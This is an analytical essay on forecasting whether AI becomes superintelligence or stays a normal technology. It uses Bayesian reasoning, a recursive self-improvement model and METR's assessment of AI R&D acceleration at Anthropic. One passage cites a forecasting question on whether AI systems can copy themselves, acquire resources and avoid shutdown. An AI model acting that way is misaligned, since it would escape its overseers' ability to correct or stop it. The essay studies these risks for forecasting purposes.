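A proof could be called "AI-generated" if a system found it after one instruction, or if mathematicians suggested the approach, discarded dozens of failed attempts and told the system where to look next. To tell how much the AI contributed, an outsider would need the instructions, the failed attempts and a list of everything people contributed. Checking the finished proof would show whether it is correct, but not who had the ideas. In either case, the AI didn't choose the problem, which mathematicians had been working on for decades.

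If the proof is correct and nobody guided the system towards it, AI can independently discover new mathematics more than two years before the date in the essay. Someone could still defend the prediction by saying that mathematics isn't science, and Naam gives a reason to take that seriously. In formal mathematics, a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check every answer without waiting for people or the physical world. He had expected AI to become superhuman in such fields, and he doesn't think success there shows that AI will develop good judgement elsewhere.

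Both sides made this prediction, so both would be wrong if it failed, but the failure could still favour one of them. Suppose Kokotajlo's group had privately given AI a 40% chance of discovering new science by 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 5%. All of them could honestly have signed the statement that it would not happen, but if it did happen, the evidence would favour Kokotajlo's group by a factor of 8. The six published no such probabilities. Their agreement about what would *probably* happen may therefore have hidden some differences of opinion that a two-day search for strongly held disagreements would miss.

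### Choosing a question that separates the views

Suppose a listener thinks that the superintelligence view and the normal technology view are equally likely to be right. The table shows how different events would change the probability she gives to the superintelligence view.

| Chance of the event if the superintelligence view is right | Chance if the normal technology view is right | Probability of the superintelligence view if the event happens | Probability if it doesn't | Average change |
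|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 51% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% | 22.5 points |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% | 49.8% | 0.5 points |

Better coding agents next year might belong in the top row. Nearly everyone expects them, so their arrival would hardly change her mind.

The last column shows how far she should expect to move before she knows the answer. In the second row, she thinks the event has a 27.5% chance of happening, which would move her by 41 points, and a 72.5% chance of not happening, which would move her by about 15.5 points. The average is 22.5. With even starting odds, there is a shortcut:

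```
average change = ½ × |p − q|
```

where *p* and *q* are the chances of the event under the two views. The event in the bottom row has a likelihood ratio of 100, ten times that of the event above it, but it is a poor choice of question. It will almost certainly not happen, and the listener will have learned almost nothing.

To find good questions for *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters which events in the coming decades would most change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They arranged the events in trees, in which the chance of a later event depends on what happened earlier. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of extinction given each possible answer to the resulting questions. The questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular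 AI questions from two forecasting websites. Eight people is a small sample, and how far they expected to change their minds may differ from how far they will.

Even good questions may not settle much soon. In the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks discussing their differences. Neither group moved far towards the other, and at the end the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, such as whether an organisation like METR would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

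The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time, so much of their disagreement was about speed. Much of the disagreement between the *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor is also about speed. Asking how fast AI is speeding up its own development should separate their views better than asking how good AI will be next year.

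In a passage that the joint essay quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor write that recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external obstacles to building and using powerful AI. But they acknowledge that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

### When self-improvement sustains itself

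Suppose researchers make one unit of progress. The better AI that results helps them make another *k* units, and each of those leads to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, the total is

```
1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)
```

One unit of progress eventually becomes two if *k* is 0.5, and ten if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is exactly 1, every round adds as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

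Naam estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop sustains itself when *k* is 1, then *k* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11 to 25% to the progress people would have made without it. He expects AI to progress very quickly compared with other technologies, but he thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

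Chan and colleagues' central estimates for the returns to research effort, *r*, were between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold, but they don't necessarily contradict Naam's. Their *r* describes what happens once AI does all the research, whereas Naam measured a loop in which people still do much of it. Progress in AI can't feed back strongly into research if each improvement has to wait for a person. Both estimates could be right if *k* rises steeply as AI takes over the last parts of the work, though Naam doubts that it will rise enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that METR published in July 2026, discusses another model of whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

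The formula leaves out time. With *k* at 0.9, one unit of progress would eventually become ten, but if each round took five years, that could look like ordinary economic growth. The formula also assumes that *k* stays constant. If *k* were 1.2 for five rounds and then fell to 0.5 because researchers had found the easiest improvements, one unit would become about 12 before the process died away, a very large but finite increase.

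Naam's main evidence is an OpenAI report on how often the company's models completed real research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and the July figure was similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate at a length of three hours. Extrapolating from another benchmark, Naam estimates about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for its GPT-6 Astra. *AI 2027* also expected about 11 hours by July 2026, which is 44 times the length of the research tasks at OpenAI.

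This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well AI does a job. It is weaker evidence that progress on real research has stopped. Naam accepts that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their models. If they assign harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate could stay flat even while the models get much better. To rule this out, OpenAI could keep a fixed set of old research tasks out of training and test each new model on it.

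A large speed-up doesn't show that *k* is large, either. Suppose AI makes a company's research twice as fast, and the next three models don't change that. The company will make two years' progress every year, but there will be no explosion. If the next models instead raise the speed-up to 3, then 5, then 9, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Finding out whether the loop could run away therefore requires measuring the speed-up repeatedly.

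### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has made the most detailed outside measurement so far. It examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, based on an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration by comparing how fast this score rose before and after October 2025. It included Anthropic's unreleased models, counting each from the day most employees got access. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed the difference to the newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto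 freno a la IA* (2026).

The published confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

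Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. Part of the team disagreed, and the conclusion also rested on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

The other figures that people quote for AI's effect on Anthropic's research are much larger:

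| Measurement | Increase | What increased |
|---|---|---|
| Informal polls of staff, October 2026 | about 12 times | How productive people felt with the best internal model |
| Code merged per day, spring 2026, compared with 2021–24 | 8 times | The amount of code |
| Survey of 130 staff, March 2026 | 4 times | The median respondent's estimate of output with Mythos Preview |
| Benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | The rate at which Anthropic's models improved |

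METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, noting that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself called the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the rise still implies that each researcher's total output has more than doubled. He had to assume that a line of code is as good as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

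All four figures could be roughly right, because doing one part of a job faster has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose coding used to take 60% of the time on a research project, and AI makes coding 12 times as fast. Coding now takes 5% of the project's old time and everything else still takes 40%, so the project is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But many of those ideas won't work, and the experiments may still have to wait for computers.

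### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Anthropic was also using more and more computing power. If each doubling raises scores by about the same amount, steady growth in computing power should produce steady progress, so it could explain the acceleration only if that growth had itself sped up. METR had access to data on this and was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up. The computing power that researchers use for experiments or for running AI assistants could still have contributed.

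Hiring may also have contributed to the acceleration. One researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its figure of about 80% for AI's share applied to October 2026 and was the team's judgement rather than a calculation.

The percentage of a speedup that is due to AI isn't well defined if the causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose hiring alone would have made progress 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast, and together they made it 1.9 times as fast. If we count AI first, it contributed 0.46 of the 0.9 increase, or 51%. If we count hiring first, AI contributed the remaining 0.6, or 67%. It would be clearer to report how fast progress would be if AI stopped helping tomorrow.

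Progress can also accelerate because people invent a better training method without help from AI, and on a graph this would look the same as the start of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability since 2023. The pattern that fitted best was a jump when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

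A company could settle much of this by choosing half of its small research projects at random, forbidding the people on them to use AI for a month, and comparing the results with the other half. In METR's experiment, AI tools slowed programmers down even though the programmers thought the tools had sped them up, which shows how wrong people's impressions can be. Anthropic might not want to slow down half of its projects, but an experiment on even twenty small ones would give better evidence than a poll.

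### The redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate *k*.

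The Indian Express reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, told critics that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible, but it would apply whether progress was about to accelerate sharply or slow down, so the redactions are hardly evidence for either view. Because of them, readers have to trust METR, which acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

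METR compared Anthropic's public August report with a private version and wrote that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reader might have suspected exaggeration instead, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The public version said that AI had not yet made research twice as fast, but Brinsa reports that the private version said it plausibly had. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

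However, the August document was a risk report, and Anthropic has promised to treat rapid AI-driven progress as a warning sign, so it had a reason to choose the lower number there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz).

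If she is right, one of the two sides' shared predictions has failed, since they expected research to speed up "but not dramatically so". That failure probably counts more against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If, for illustration, a doubling by late 2026 had a probability of 0.5 on the superintelligence view and 0.2 on the normal technology view, someone starting at even odds would become 71% confident in the superintelligence view. This assumes the doubling happened. If the true speedup is 1.3, which METR considers possible, that would be expected on both views and the odds should barely change.

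METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress within the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of significant ones. That counts a little against the normal technology view. But METR was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times. It also examined obstacles inside the company, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the hard limits to lie outside it, where AI has to do work that nobody can easily specify or check, and METR's benchmark measurements leave out such work.

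The assessment also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Naam cites a similar result from Anthropic, a graph showing that the company's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research tasks but complete none autonomously. On either view, such a loop still depends on people.

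### Results that would count against each view

After the joint essay appeared, a reader asked what specific evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Some measurements would bear directly on what they disagree about:

| What to measure | Result that would count against the normal technology view | Result that would count against the superintelligence view |
|---|---|---|
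| How much faster AI makes AI progress | It reaches 5 times and rises with each new model | It stays near 2 while AI takes over more and more of the research |
| Longest real research tasks that AI usually completes alone | They grow from minutes to weeks | They stay under a day for years while benchmark scores keep rising |
| Performance on work that is hard to check | It improves about as fast as coding and mathematics, with little real-world practice | It falls further and further behind |
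| What happens once AI does all AI research | Large gains in general ability follow within months | Progress continues at its old pace for years |

The last measurement would separate the views best but would be available latest. A self-sustaining loop that improved only scores on tasks computers can check would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict that obstacles in the outside world will limit what such a system can do. The loop would refute them if the resulting AI could soon do nearly any job well. Nordhaus's economic tests might eventually show that, but probably too late to serve as a warning.

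Measurements from outside the companies would help because no company could redact them. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such counts can rise just because people search harder or report more of what they find. But if AI research were becoming 25 times as fast, more new algorithms should appear in these records, unless companies were keeping them secret.

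Both sides can also escape an unwelcome result by changing their dates, unless they state their probabilities beforehand. For example, each could state the probability that, by the end of 2028, METR or a similar organisation will estimate that AI is making some company's progress at least five times as fast as people could manage alone. If the superintelligence side said 0.50 and the normal technology side said 0.05, the question would be as informative as the one in the second row of the earlier table. But someone like Lifland, who in 2025 put strong AGI around 2035, might say only 0.25. A "yes" would then raise a listener from even odds to 83% confidence in the superintelligence view, while a "no" would lower her only to 44%. She would have to ask again in 2030 and 2032, and a series of "no" answers would be much stronger evidence than the first alone.

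A fivefold speedup in AI research is a useful threshold because AI can't easily reach it while people still do much of the work. The reader who questioned the two sides imagined AI doing 60 to 70% of AI research while people still supplied the creative ideas, and asked whether that would count as normal technology. If AI did 70% instantly and people did the other 30% at their usual speed, research would be about 3.3 times as fast. For a fivefold speedup, AI would have to do at least 80% of the work, or help people do their share faster.
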